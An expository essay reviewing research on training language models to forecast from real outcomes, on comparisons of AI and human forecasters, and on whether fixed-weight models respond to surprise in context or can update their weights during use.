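| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Always answering 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and the untrained model did only slightly better. Its log score on the Metaculus questions was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 for always answering 50%. The trained model also did better than a model seven times its size.

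Always answering 50% is a very weak comparison, though. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual questions may still know the base rate, which is how often such questions come out "yes". *Future-as-Label* doesn't report its base rates. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used the same procedure to make its questions, reports a base rate of 28.5% for its test set. Always answering 28.5% there would give a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of −0.598. On the generated questions in the first study, the trained model scored 0.198 and −0.598. If the base rate was similar, the model had learned little of use beyond it. The Metaculus result looks stronger, since a constant forecast could match the Brier score of 0.179 only if at most 23% or at least 77% of those questions came out "yes".

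The follow-up started with a better model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose Brier score of 0.186 before training already beat predicting the base rate. Training with the Brier score as the reward improved this to 0.165. The model mostly learned how confident to be, and its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057. It became only slightly better at telling which events would happen. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, it gave the event that happened a higher probability 75% of the time, up from 72% before training.

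The follow-up also compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. All five give the same incentive to be truthful, but calibration error ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. Most of these results come from one training run per rule.

### Open-ended questions from the news

Yes-or-no questions often reward bad reasoning, because a model can favor the right answer by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead asked questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model had to give a name and the probability that the name was correct.

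The training questions came from 248,321 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote three questions for each article, and a second removed unclear ones and picked the best of the rest. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote them, and a text search removed any that still did. This left 52,183 questions. Training a model on the unedited questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

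Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score to this format. If the model gives its answer a probability of q, it scores 1 − (1 − q)² when right and −q² when wrong. For an answer with a true chance c of being right, the expected score is

2cq − q²,

which is highest at q = c, where it equals c². An honest guess with a 10% chance is therefore worth only 0.01, hardly better than answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. A model trained on this score alone did just that about 40% of the time. Adding a point for each right answer raises the value of the same guess to 0.11 without changing the best q, and it cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. When the model earned a point for right answers and nothing for calibration, its Brier score on this scale was negative, so its stated probabilities were worse than always reporting zero.

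The final model, OpenForecaster8B, has 8 billion weights. Chandak and colleagues tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets they hadn't used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was right more often than Qwen3-235B, although other large models were right more often than it was. Base rates can't explain these results as they might with yes-or-no questions, because a model can't work out an answer such as a prime minister's name from knowing that most events don't happen.

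Calibration also improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The model seems to have learned something general about when it is likely to be wrong. Other skills carried over less well. In a comparison using 20,000 questions of each kind, training on yes-or-no questions hardly helped with open-ended ones, and training on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on Metaculus.

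Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's forecasts about events up to 2028 were consistent with each other. They report improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures in the main text, but the detailed results in the appendix show 15% and 4%. The model got worse on one of the simplest checks, whether its probabilities for an event happening and not happening add up to 1.

### Problems with the outcomes

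In both studies, another model reads news text to determine the outcomes. A false report therefore teaches the model being trained a false outcome, and an unreported event can't become a question. The questions in Chandak and colleagues' training set seem fairly reliable when checked against their source articles, since a language model with access to the article gave the expected answer 95% of the time.

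Some test answers may also have been in the models' original training text. Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events came after Qwen3-32B's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training text ends. Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3's developers have not published this date, so their own test period starts in May 2025, after the models' release in April. Turtel and colleagues' test forecasts begin in February. The model's poor scores before forecasting training suggest that it didn't remember many answers, but the training could have taught it to use what it did remember better.

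Everyone who wrote *Future-as-Label* works for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose platform generated the data. They published the training data and the trained model, which makes their results easier to check. Chandak and colleagues, who work at research institutes in Tübingen, provide independent evidence that training on outcomes helps.

A single outcome is also a noisy training signal. A forecast of 1/6 that a die will land on six is correct, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 1 scores higher. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this matters with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. If the answer was 60, the feedback was 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, and the model had to learn to answer 60. In one run it learned almost as if it had been given the true answers, but in another the result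 was closer to that of a model with no useful feedback. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that with enough training on the same outcomes, a model may start giving forecasts close to 0 or 100%, a sign that it has stopped reasoning about the evidence.

Both studies trained their models offline, after the events had ended. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between presenting questions in date order and shuffling them, so the model wasn't learning from the news as it unfolded. *FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to Sutton's idea of learning during normal life. At eight each evening it collects questions about the next day, and once the outcomes are available, it uses them to update the model's weights.

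### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on standard questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are forecasters with exceptional records. On questions from prediction markets and similar sites, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this compared improving machines with human predictions that hadn't been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledged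 the weakness and planned to collect new human predictions in the autumn.

Direct contests between AI and human forecasters have had similar results. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In another Metaculus contest, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the 2026 contest.

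Some of this success may come from copying people. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it, after allowing for the number tested. Because the superforecasters also failed to reliably beat the price, the result is more a reason to doubt the benchmark as a measure of independent judgement than to doubt machines in particular.

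AI systems are also less proven on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on them. Outcomes help less here because only one candidate wins, so forecasts of what would happen if the other had won can't be checked. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what the election result would cause, for the same reason that the taxi driver's records didn't show how long the main road takes on an average day.

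These rankings don't test training on outcomes, because the leading systems are mostly general language models that search the news, split questions into parts and combine several forecasts, although some companies also train their own models. If anything, the results count against Sutton's claim that such models can predict only what people would say. A model that learned most of what it knows from text can forecast events about as well as a superforecaster when it has current news to read.

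### Whether the reward or the events did the work

Turtel and colleagues' method uses both a reward and observed events, so its success could be due to either. The reward is a log score, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed and the event in place of the next token, so it could correct a forecast directly, as the delta rule does. Turtel and colleagues say that, in expectation, maximising their reward amounts to maximising the likelihood of the outcomes. This is slightly imprecise, because the model's forecasts vary between attempts and the reward also favours consistency. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have an average log score of −0.40, while two forecasts of 0.7 average −0.36.

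*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward whose average effect is exactly half that of ordinary error correction. A program picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities, then receives 1 − p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong, where p is the probability it gave that answer. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and "yes" is right. It picks "yes" 60% of the time and receives 0.4, and picks "no" 40% of the time and receives −0.4. Both cases push up the raw score for "yes", by 0.192 on average. Ordinary error correction, which follows the slope of the Brier score summed over both answers, would push it up by 0.384. A forecaster doesn't need such a reward, because the outcome shows how every possible forecast would have scored.

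The reward is more useful for training the steps before the forecast. An outcome can correct a probability directly, but it doesn't show how the model should have reasoned or what it should have looked up, and nobody has a list of correct steps for it to copy. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for forecasts it made after searching the web. Calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and the average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

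Neither of the two main studies separates the reward from the events. Turtel and colleagues compared their trained model only with untrained ones. Chandak and colleagues changed the reward, but every version still depended on real outcomes. They also tried training the model to copy another model's reasoning before the reinforcement learning, but that adds imitation and doesn't remove the reward. A proper test would train the same model on the same questions, with the same amount of computation, in four ways:

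| Target | Training signal | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | Reward | The result to be explained |
| Actual outcomes | Direct error correction, no reward | How much the reward adds |
| Market prices on the forecast date | Reward | How much events add to people's opinions |
| Outcomes shuffled between questions | Reward | How much comes from learning the base rate and the format |

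The researchers would have to score all four against what happened. Levy came closest to the third comparison and reported that models learn better from market prices than from outcomes. But the two experiments used different questions and sources of information, and Levy measured success mainly by closeness to market prices. A model that copies the crowd scores well on that measure even where the crowd is wrong, as it might be about the rocket launches.

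Whether outcomes or market prices are the better training target probably depends on how many similar events there are, as Lee and colleagues argue. Suppose events of some kind happen 60% of the time, but the market price always implies 70%. The market is then off by 10 percentage points, which is also the typical error of an average of 24 outcomes. With fewer outcomes the market is the better guide, but with 100 the average is typically off by only about 5 points. Training only on prices would also make it hard for a model to predict better than the market.

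Some evidence suggests that much of the gain doesn't need reinforcement learning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey that calls for comparing approaches with equal data and computation, reports that using a separate program to adjust a model's finished forecasts worked better than training the model to forecast. This result, together with the follow-up's finding that calibration improved much more than the ability to tell events apart, suggests that the outcomes matter more than the reward does for getting probabilities right. The reward probably matters more for learning what to search for and how to reason about it. If shuffled outcomes gave most of the benefit, though, the model would have learned mainly that most things people ask about don't happen, and little about particular events.

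## How a language model with fixed weights responds to surprise within its context

The forecasting models improved because developers changed their weights once the outcomes were known. Most language models in use, however, have fixed weights. Sutton told Patel that such a model "will not be surprised by what happens next" and won't change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that models do adjust within their context. His example was a model that starts on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong and tries another.

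Sutton's statement makes claims about both surprise and change. During training, a program measures the model's surprise at each token as the cross-entropy loss and uses it to adjust the weights. When people use the model, usually nothing outside the network measures this surprise.

The model's predictions change as it reads because they depend on all the text so far, but this alone doesn't show that it responds to surprise. A program could make every word it has just seen 5 percentage points more likely to occur again, whether or not it had expected the word. A learner that responds to surprise should change its predictions more after an unexpected word than after an expected one, and researchers can test for that.

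### Correcting one's own mathematics

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 398. It then checks by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, gets 408, and corrects its answer. Everything it used was in the question, its own text or its weights, so it was not responding to an outside event. The check was still useful because it exposed an error. Similarly, a diner who adds up a bill twice and gets different totals learns that at least one is wrong, without learning anything new about the meal.

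Patel's example therefore shows that a model can change course, but it doesn't answer Sutton's point about events. A better example would be a model that queries a booking system for a train on Tuesday and is told that the line is closed for repairs. The model couldn't have worked this out from its own text, so if it then suggests a bus, it has adjusted to an event.

In both cases the network receives tokens and predicts what comes next, and nothing in its basic design separates its own words from reports of events. It has to learn the difference in training. In Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, a model that had not learned it treated its own guess as evidence about where the prize was.

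### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model learns in context by implicitly performing Bayesian updating. The model was trained on text from many kinds of source, and to predict a document well it has to infer which kind of source the document came from.

Suppose a model has read many weather diaries. Of these, 80% came from a wet town where it rains on 90% of days, and 20% from a dry town where it rains on 30%. The model now starts a diary that doesn't name the town. Before the first entry, the probability of rain is

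0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

If the first entry records rain, the probability that this is the wet town rises to 92%, and the probability of rain the next day rises to 85%. If it records a dry day, those probabilities fall to 36% and 52%. The unexpected dry entry changes the rain forecast by 26 percentage points, compared with 7 for the expected rainy one. The weights stay the same because they already encode the weather patterns of both towns, and the network only has to infer which town the entries describe.

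Bayesian updating can even match the delta rule exactly. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and gives this estimate as much weight as nine days of observations. After a wet day, the new estimate is

(9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.28,

which is what the rain program got with a step size of 0.1. The only difference is that the Bayesian's next step size will be 1/11, since the estimate now rests on ten days. So if a model changes more after a surprise, this doesn't by itself show whether it is correcting errors or inferring where the text came from.

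### In-context learning as gradient descent

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer with suitable weights can process examples in its context in a way equivalent to gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For squared error, it is the delta rule.

Suppose the context contains one example, in which the input x = 1 goes with the output y = 2, followed by a query with x = 2. Someone could fit the rule y = w × x by gradient descent, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5. The error on the example is 2 − 0 = 2, so

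new w = 0 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1,
answer to the query = 1 × 2 = 2.

Transformers use attention layers to bring in information from earlier in the text. An attention layer measures how well the query matches each earlier item, then adds up what those items contain in proportion to the match. In a simplified version called linear attention, the match is just the product of the two inputs:

match = 1 × 2 = 2,
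answer to the query = 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2.

Here the 0.5 is built into the layer's fixed weights, the next number is the example's output, and the last is the match. Both methods multiply the same four numbers, but in a different order. Gradient descent combines the example's input and output into w and then applies w to the query, whereas attention first multiplies the example's input by the query and never computes w. With more examples, both methods add one such product for each, so they still give the same result.

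Because w started at zero, the error was the same as the output, and one layer could get the right result without subtracting a prediction. A second step requires the remaining error. The first layer can supply it by also processing the example and subtracting the updated prediction from the output, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1. The second layer then adds 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 to the answer, making it 3. A third layer would make it 3.5, on the way to 4. The internal activity of such a network contains a prediction error, which the network uses to improve its answer while its weights stay fixed.

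Large language models may not work like this. Their attention layers usually pass the matches through softmax, which makes them add up to 1. If there is only one example, its share is 1 whatever the query is, so the layer contributes the same amount for a query of 2 as for a query of 200. Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that such demonstrations rely on training designed to produce in-context learning, whereas real models learn it as a by-product of predicting text. They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in real models and found inconsistencies.

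An answer of 2 wouldn't identify the method either, because a Bayesian who expects w to be near zero and thinks the outputs are as variable as w would also answer 2. Ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting w directly, gives 4. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on problems of this kind and reported that the transformers can carry out any of these three methods.

### The priming test

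Zhou, Frank and McCoy (*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, 2025) avoided the first of Shen and colleagues' objections by testing ordinary pretrained models on English sentences. English speakers can write "the pilot sent the mayor a parcel" (the double-object form) or "the pilot sent a parcel to the mayor" (the prepositional form). People who have just encountered one form are more likely to use it, which psychologists call structural priming. Priming is stronger when the form is unusual for the verb (the inverse frequency effect). "Give" usually takes the double-object form, so "gave a ticket to the guard" has a stronger priming effect than "gave the guard a ticket".

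One theory of priming is that a form stays active in memory for a short time after someone encounters it. This would make the form easier to reuse by the same amount for every verb. Another theory is that people constantly predict which form is coming and correct themselves when they are wrong, so a less expected form has a larger effect.

Suppose a reader starts out choosing the prepositional form half the time and adjusts that rate by a tenth of each prediction error. One verb takes the prepositional form 20% of the time, and another takes it 80%.

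| Sentence just read | Chance of prepositional form next, after the 20% verb | After the 80% verb |
|---|---|---|
| Double-object | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Prepositional | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The chance is 0.06 lower after the verb that favours the prepositional form, whichever form the reader has just read. The verbs' preferences differ by 0.6, so the slope of the chance against preference is −0.06 / 0.6 = −0.1. Lingering activation alone would give a slope of zero.

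Zhou and colleagues measured these slopes with 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair shared no words, so repeating a word couldn't explain the result. For each model, they calculated each verb's preference from the probabilities the model assigned to both forms. As a check, they first trained GPT2-small on single sentences, changing its weights by explicit error correction. Both slopes were negative, but only the slope for double-object sentences was clearly below zero.

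They then kept the weights fixed and put one sentence before the other. The table shows the slopes separately for sentences in which the recipient was a pronoun ("sent him a parcel") and for the rest. A dagger marks slopes whose 95% confidence interval is entirely below zero.

| Model | Weights | Pronoun, after prepositional | Pronoun, after double-object | No pronoun, after prepositional | No pronoun, after double-object |
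|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 85 million | 0.011 | −0.007 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| GPT2-medium | 302 million | −0.013 | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.035 |
| GPT2-large | 708 million | 0.011 | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.020 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.5 billion | −0.020 | −0.086† | −0.026 | −0.111 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.5 billion | −0.012 | −0.095† | −0.013 | −0.102 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | −0.059† | −0.099† | −0.066 | −0.177 |
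| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 175 billion | −0.078† | −0.078† | −0.064 | −0.145 |

All the models showed ordinary priming, but the GPT2 models showed no inverse frequency effect. The Llama models showed a noisy one, and GPT-3 showed a clear one only with pronouns. Zhou and colleagues think the effect is clearer with pronouns because sentences like "sent him a parcel" are more common in training text. They also conclude that larger models have a stronger effect, but the evidence is a little uneven. The slope after double-object sentences with pronouns is no steeper in GPT-3 than in Llama-2-7B, even though GPT-3 has about 27 times as many weights. The three families of model also had different training data.

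They infer from these results that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. The inference depends on an assumption from psychology that only error-driven learning can produce the effect. As the diaries show, Bayesian updating can also produce larger changes after less expected observations, although one could reasonably call that error-driven too.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) reports inverse frequency effects in several models, including Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral, and suggests another possible explanation. If people adapt more after an unusual construction, their writing will show it, and a model trained on that writing can learn the pattern. The model's apparent response to surprise would then imitate how people respond, which is close to what Sutton thinks language models do in general.

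However, a model could hardly imitate this pattern without tracking how unusual each construction is for its verb. The explanation is therefore more about where the ability came from than whether the model has it. Jumelet and colleagues suggest testing the explanation by training models on text whose patterns the researchers control.

### Looking for the error inside the model

In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error in the internal activity of Llama-2-13B. They gave the model several sentences with the same verb and construction, then recorded its activity at the verb of the next sentence. They averaged ten recordings into a list of numbers, called a steering vector, and added it to the model's activity while it read a sentence with no context. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, the vector shifted the model towards the construction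 it came from.

They then worked out how the vectors varied with the verb's preference and edited them accordingly. When they swapped the preferences, so that a preference of 0.8 for the prepositional form became 0.2, the relation between preference and priming reversed. When they gave every verb the same preference, the relation disappeared. The model was therefore using the information about preference, not just storing it in a form the researchers could read.

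But the unedited vectors did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Verbs that favoured the prepositional form pushed the model further towards it, which is the opposite of what an error-driven learner would do. The researchers then looked for the prediction error separately. They defined it as the verb's preference for the prepositional form, minus 1 if the example was prepositional. For a verb with a preference of 0.8, the error is −0.2 after a prepositional example and 0.8 after a double-object one. They found this quantity in the vectors, and editing it from layer 15 onwards changed the model's choices as an error-driven update should.

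The vectors contain something like an error, but adding them to the model's activity doesn't reproduce the update that the error should drive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that adding a vector imitates lingering activation, while the error-driven part may be more like a temporary change in the network's calculations. They are cautious about the error because their measure of it depends heavily on which construction the example used. They also recorded activity only at the verb, so they may have missed a relevant signal later in the sentence.

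### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

Priming involves errors about the form of a sentence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked in Llama 3 70B for errors about rewards and future states, the kind that Sutton's temporal-difference learning uses.

In the first task, the model chose left or right twice in each round, and only the second choice earned a reward. To do well, it had to learn how the first choice affected the options for the second. It played 30 rounds, the first seven with random choices, and the results built up in its context. Over 100 repetitions it clearly beat chance, whereas a version with 8 billion weights did not. A reinforcement learner that used future rewards predicted the model's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards. A program that predicted the model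 would repeat its earlier choices did worse than chance.

The model represents each token with 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers, too many to search one by one with much confidence. Demircan and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these numbers from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared the features with the temporal-difference errors that a reinforcement learner would have made on the same choices. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the error. When they changed the rewards or the effects of the choices halfway through, this feature jumped at the same points as the error.

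Lesioning the feature by setting it to zero made the model choose significantly worse and behave less like a reinforcement learner. Doing the same to whichever feature in that layer was least correlated with the error did not make the model behave less like a reinforcement learner.

Another of their tasks had no rewards. The model read 401 place names from a random walk around 15 places in three tightly connected groups, predicting each next name. A learner can use temporal-difference errors to estimate how often each place will come up, giving less weight to later visits. The model's best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with those errors. No feature had a correlation above 0.18 with simple surprise at the next name, as measured by a program that counted which names followed which. Lesioning the best-matching feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The original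 accuracy was already close to the maximum possible, because each place led to about four others at random.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the error accounts for about a third of the variation in the feature (0.58² = 0.34), so someone could estimate the error from the feature. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature, which is what the lesions test. Choosing the best match from many candidates also tends to exaggerate the correlation.

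A lesion shows that the model's behaviour depends on the feature, but not what the feature represents. Removing a fuse stops a lift, for example, even though the fuse carries no information about which floor the lift is on. Lesioning a second feature helps to rule out that any damage would have the same effect. But a feature unrelated to the task may hardly have been active, so removing it would do little anyway.

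Together, the results make it likely that the model computes something similar to a temporal-difference error and uses it. A stronger test would raise the feature after an ordinary reward and see whether the model then favours that choice, as if the reward had been better than expected. Demircan and colleagues forced the feature to a large negative value, but they measured the effect on later layers, which then tracked values and errors less well. They acknowledge that they don't know how the network computes the feature and that they studied only one family of models. If they are right, pretraining on text produced a form of temporal-difference learning, the method Sutton introduced.

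### Unexpected progress in a model's own reasoning

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou's *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) is relevant to Patel's mathematics example. They looked for signs that a model registers when its reasoning is going better or worse than expected, using Qwen models already trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution many times from the end of each one. If 3 out of 10 attempts succeed from the end of one paragraph and 8 out of 10 from the end of the next, the second paragraph raised the chance of success by 0.5. This change is a temporal-difference error, with the chance of a correct answer as the value. They trained a small network to estimate these errors from the model's internal activity, and found that the network needed fewer than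 1% of the neurons in a layer. They call these dopamine neurons, by analogy with the cells that signal reward prediction errors in animals. The activity of one of these neurons peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

The estimated error can also help models solve problems. Xu and colleagues had three models write four versions of each paragraph and used the estimated error to choose one. The models solved an average of 72.3% of problems this way, compared with 66.1% when the version was chosen at random and 67.3% with the best other method tested.

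They silenced a different group, value neurons, which predict the chance of success itself. Silencing the top 1% of these in a single layer reduced one model's score on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference. In the layer where they tested recall of facts, silencing the value neurons hardly affected it.

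This is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests. In one layer, silencing neurons that a standard method selected as important, without reference to reward, also cut the score by 27 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some value neurons may simply be the ones with the largest activity, and describe the lesions as preliminary. The evidence for the dopamine neurons is mainly the correlation and the fact that the signal helps to choose better paragraphs.

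If the finding holds up, Patel's model may have been surprised in a fairly literal sense when it abandoned its first approach. The surprise would have been about its chances of reaching the right answer, and reinforcement learning had made those chances useful to track. But the model was responding to its own text. It could be confident in a wrong argument, and no external event would correct it unless it ran a program or got an answer from someone.

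### Adapting to an unfamiliar maze

The context can also be a record of events. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, trained networks to predict what a camera would show next as it moved through simulated mazes. Like language models, these networks can adapt through their context while their weights stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can adapt. It can identify which of its training environments it is in, as the diary reader worked out which town it was. This works badly in a new environment, because the closest match may still be wrong however much data the network receives. Alternatively, the network can learn the new environment from the record of what followed each action. Under simplified conditions, they prove an upper limit on the second method's error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length,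 so a record four times as long halves the limit.

One network was trained on 32,000 mazes and another on 128, with the same total number of images for each. Both were tested on mazes in neither training set. The table shows image quality in decibels, where a gain of 10 means the squared error fell to a tenth.

| Training | 1 step of context | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
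| 32,000 mazes | 16.37 | 21.24 | 23.17 | 24.66 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes | 17.54 | 19.43 | 20.96 | 21.54 | 21.52 |

The network trained on more mazes started slightly behind but adapted much better, and its squared error had fallen by about 85% by the end. The network trained on 128 mazes did better still in the mazes it was trained on, reaching 26.00, so it had mainly learned to recognise those mazes.

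These results don't show that surprise drove the improvement, because a longer record also gives the network more images to look up. A more direct test would replace the observations with the network's own predictions. There would then be no prediction error, so a network that learns from error should stop improving, however long the record becomes. If it kept improving, something other than prediction error would have to explain the improvement.

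### How much of Sutton's claim survives

Sutton's claim is false if it means that a model with fixed weights can't change its predictions in response to an unexpected event. The maze networks did so over thousands of steps, and Llama did so when its rewards changed. The more specific claim that models don't respond to surprise as such is probably false too, at least for larger models. However, the priming results are evidence against it only in some conditions, and no one has yet traced the whole process from an error to the change it causes.

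Pretraining seems to have produced this ability, since GPT2 showed no inverse frequency effect and the smaller Llama model failed at the two-choice task. Sutton could reply that using an ability produced by pretraining isn't learning. But evolution gave rats the ability to link two sounds, and we still say that a rat learns when it links them.

Sutton has a stronger case about how long the change lasts. Suppose a model behaves like the rain program within its context. It starts each conversation with an estimate of 0.2, updates it with a step size of 0.1, and reads reports of ten wet days in a row. Its estimate reaches 0.72 by the end of the conversation, but the next conversation starts at 0.2 again. After a hundred such conversations, the model has read reports of a thousand wet days, yet the first wet day in the next conversation still surprises it by 1.61 nats, as much as the very first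 one did. A program that kept its estimate between conversations would hardly be surprised by that day.

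## Updating a language model's weights while it is in use

A language model that learned during use would need somewhere to store what it had learned, and Sutton thinks it belongs in the weights. The simplest way to change the weights during use is to continue pretraining, which learns from prediction error without any reward. After the model reads each token, a program can calculate the cross-entropy loss on its prediction of that token and adjust the weights.

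### Training on the text as the model reads it

Tomas Mikolov and other researchers tried this in the 2010s under the name dynamic evaluation. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, revived and extended the idea. They call it test-time training, and in its basic form the rule is

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the loss on the latest token.

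Suppose a report mentions a Dr Okafor, and the model gave "Okafor" a probability of 1% after "Dr", with many other names sharing the rest. A step of 1 applied directly to the raw scores would raise that probability to 2.6%. If the model had given the name 90%, the same step would have raised it only to 91%. The change is larger when the name is more surprising, and it stays in the weights after the name has dropped out of the model's context.

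Tandon and colleagues first tested the rule on a transformer with its attention layers removed. Such a network processes only the current token, so it can retain information from earlier in the text only by changing its weights. Updating an ordinarily trained version helped only slightly, because ordinary training had optimized the weights to predict well as they were, rather than to improve after a few updates.

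They therefore changed the original training. The network now updated its weights as it processed each training text, just as it would in use, and the training procedure adjusted the starting weights to reduce the loss over the whole text. This is called meta-learning, or learning how to learn. With the new starting weights, the stripped-down network predicted almost as well as a transformer with attention.

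In the full method, the model updates about every 1,000 tokens, because updating after each one is slow and unstable. Attention to the latest 8,000 tokens lets the model use text it has not yet been updated on. Updates change only one type of layer, and only in the last quarter of the network. In each block that changes, a second layer stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

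### Better predictions and poor recall

In a model with 760 million weights, test-time training lowered the average loss from 2.827 to 2.805 nats, which is like raising the probability of the right token from 10% to 10.2%. More impressively, a model with 3 billion weights that used test-time training kept its advantage on texts of up to 128,000 tokens over full attention, which looks back at every earlier token. It also read a text of that length 2.7 times as fast as full attention did.

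The model was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so some of the gain doesn't come from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model's starting weights only have to suit the text immediately ahead, since updates will supply different weights for later text.

The method does badly when a model has to recall an exact detail. When the researchers hid a pass-key in a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time and one with test-time training found it 6% of the time. A model with the same limited attention but no updates found it 7% of the time, so the updates failed to store the pass-key rather than erasing it. Reading the pass-key must have produced a large prediction error, but the meta-learning favoured only updates that helped predict the rest of a text, and storing a random string that appears once does almost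 nothing to help with that.

Training is also 3.4 times slower than for full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and developers do most of their pretraining on short texts. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, avoid starting from scratch by adapting released models with some further training. In selected layers, they pair the activity at one token with the network's internal state at the next, and change the layer's weights so that the activity produces something closer to that state:

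change = step size × (target − layer's output) × activity.

This is the delta rule again. During the preparatory training, the researchers use the whole target without subtracting the model's prediction, because otherwise each change would depend on the ones before it and a computer could not calculate them in parallel. When the model is in use, it can read the whole prompt first, so a single calculation finds the best overall change and restores the error term.

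The four adapted models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, gained between 2.9 and 4.1 points on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. On questions about real long documents, the two models tested gained 5.6 and 3.7 points. Scores for general knowledge and common sense stayed about the same.

However, Ouyang and colleagues restore the original weights after each example, and Tandon and colleagues also start each text from the same weights. Anything the model had learned about Dr Okafor would be lost before the next conversation. Both methods show that a language model's weights can change in use, but they don't yet provide the lasting change that Sutton wants. Tandon and colleagues mention a robot-control study in which leaving out the reset produced a much larger improvement. For a language model, leaving it out would also let damage from the updates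 build up.

### Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity

Learning something true can cause the damage. Suppose a program predicts whether a bird can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, by adding a weight for feathers to a weight for flippers. After training on many sparrows, it has a weight of 1 for feathers and 0 for flippers. It is then trained only on penguins, which have both and can't fly. Its first prediction is 1, so the error is −1, and the delta rule lowers both weights equally until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The program now gets penguins right but gives a sparrow only a 50% chance of flying.

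Weights of 1 and −1 would have given correct predictions for both birds. The program would have learned those weights if sparrows had kept appearing among the penguins. Pretraining mixes its documents for much the same reason, but a model in use receives only whatever its user is working on that day.

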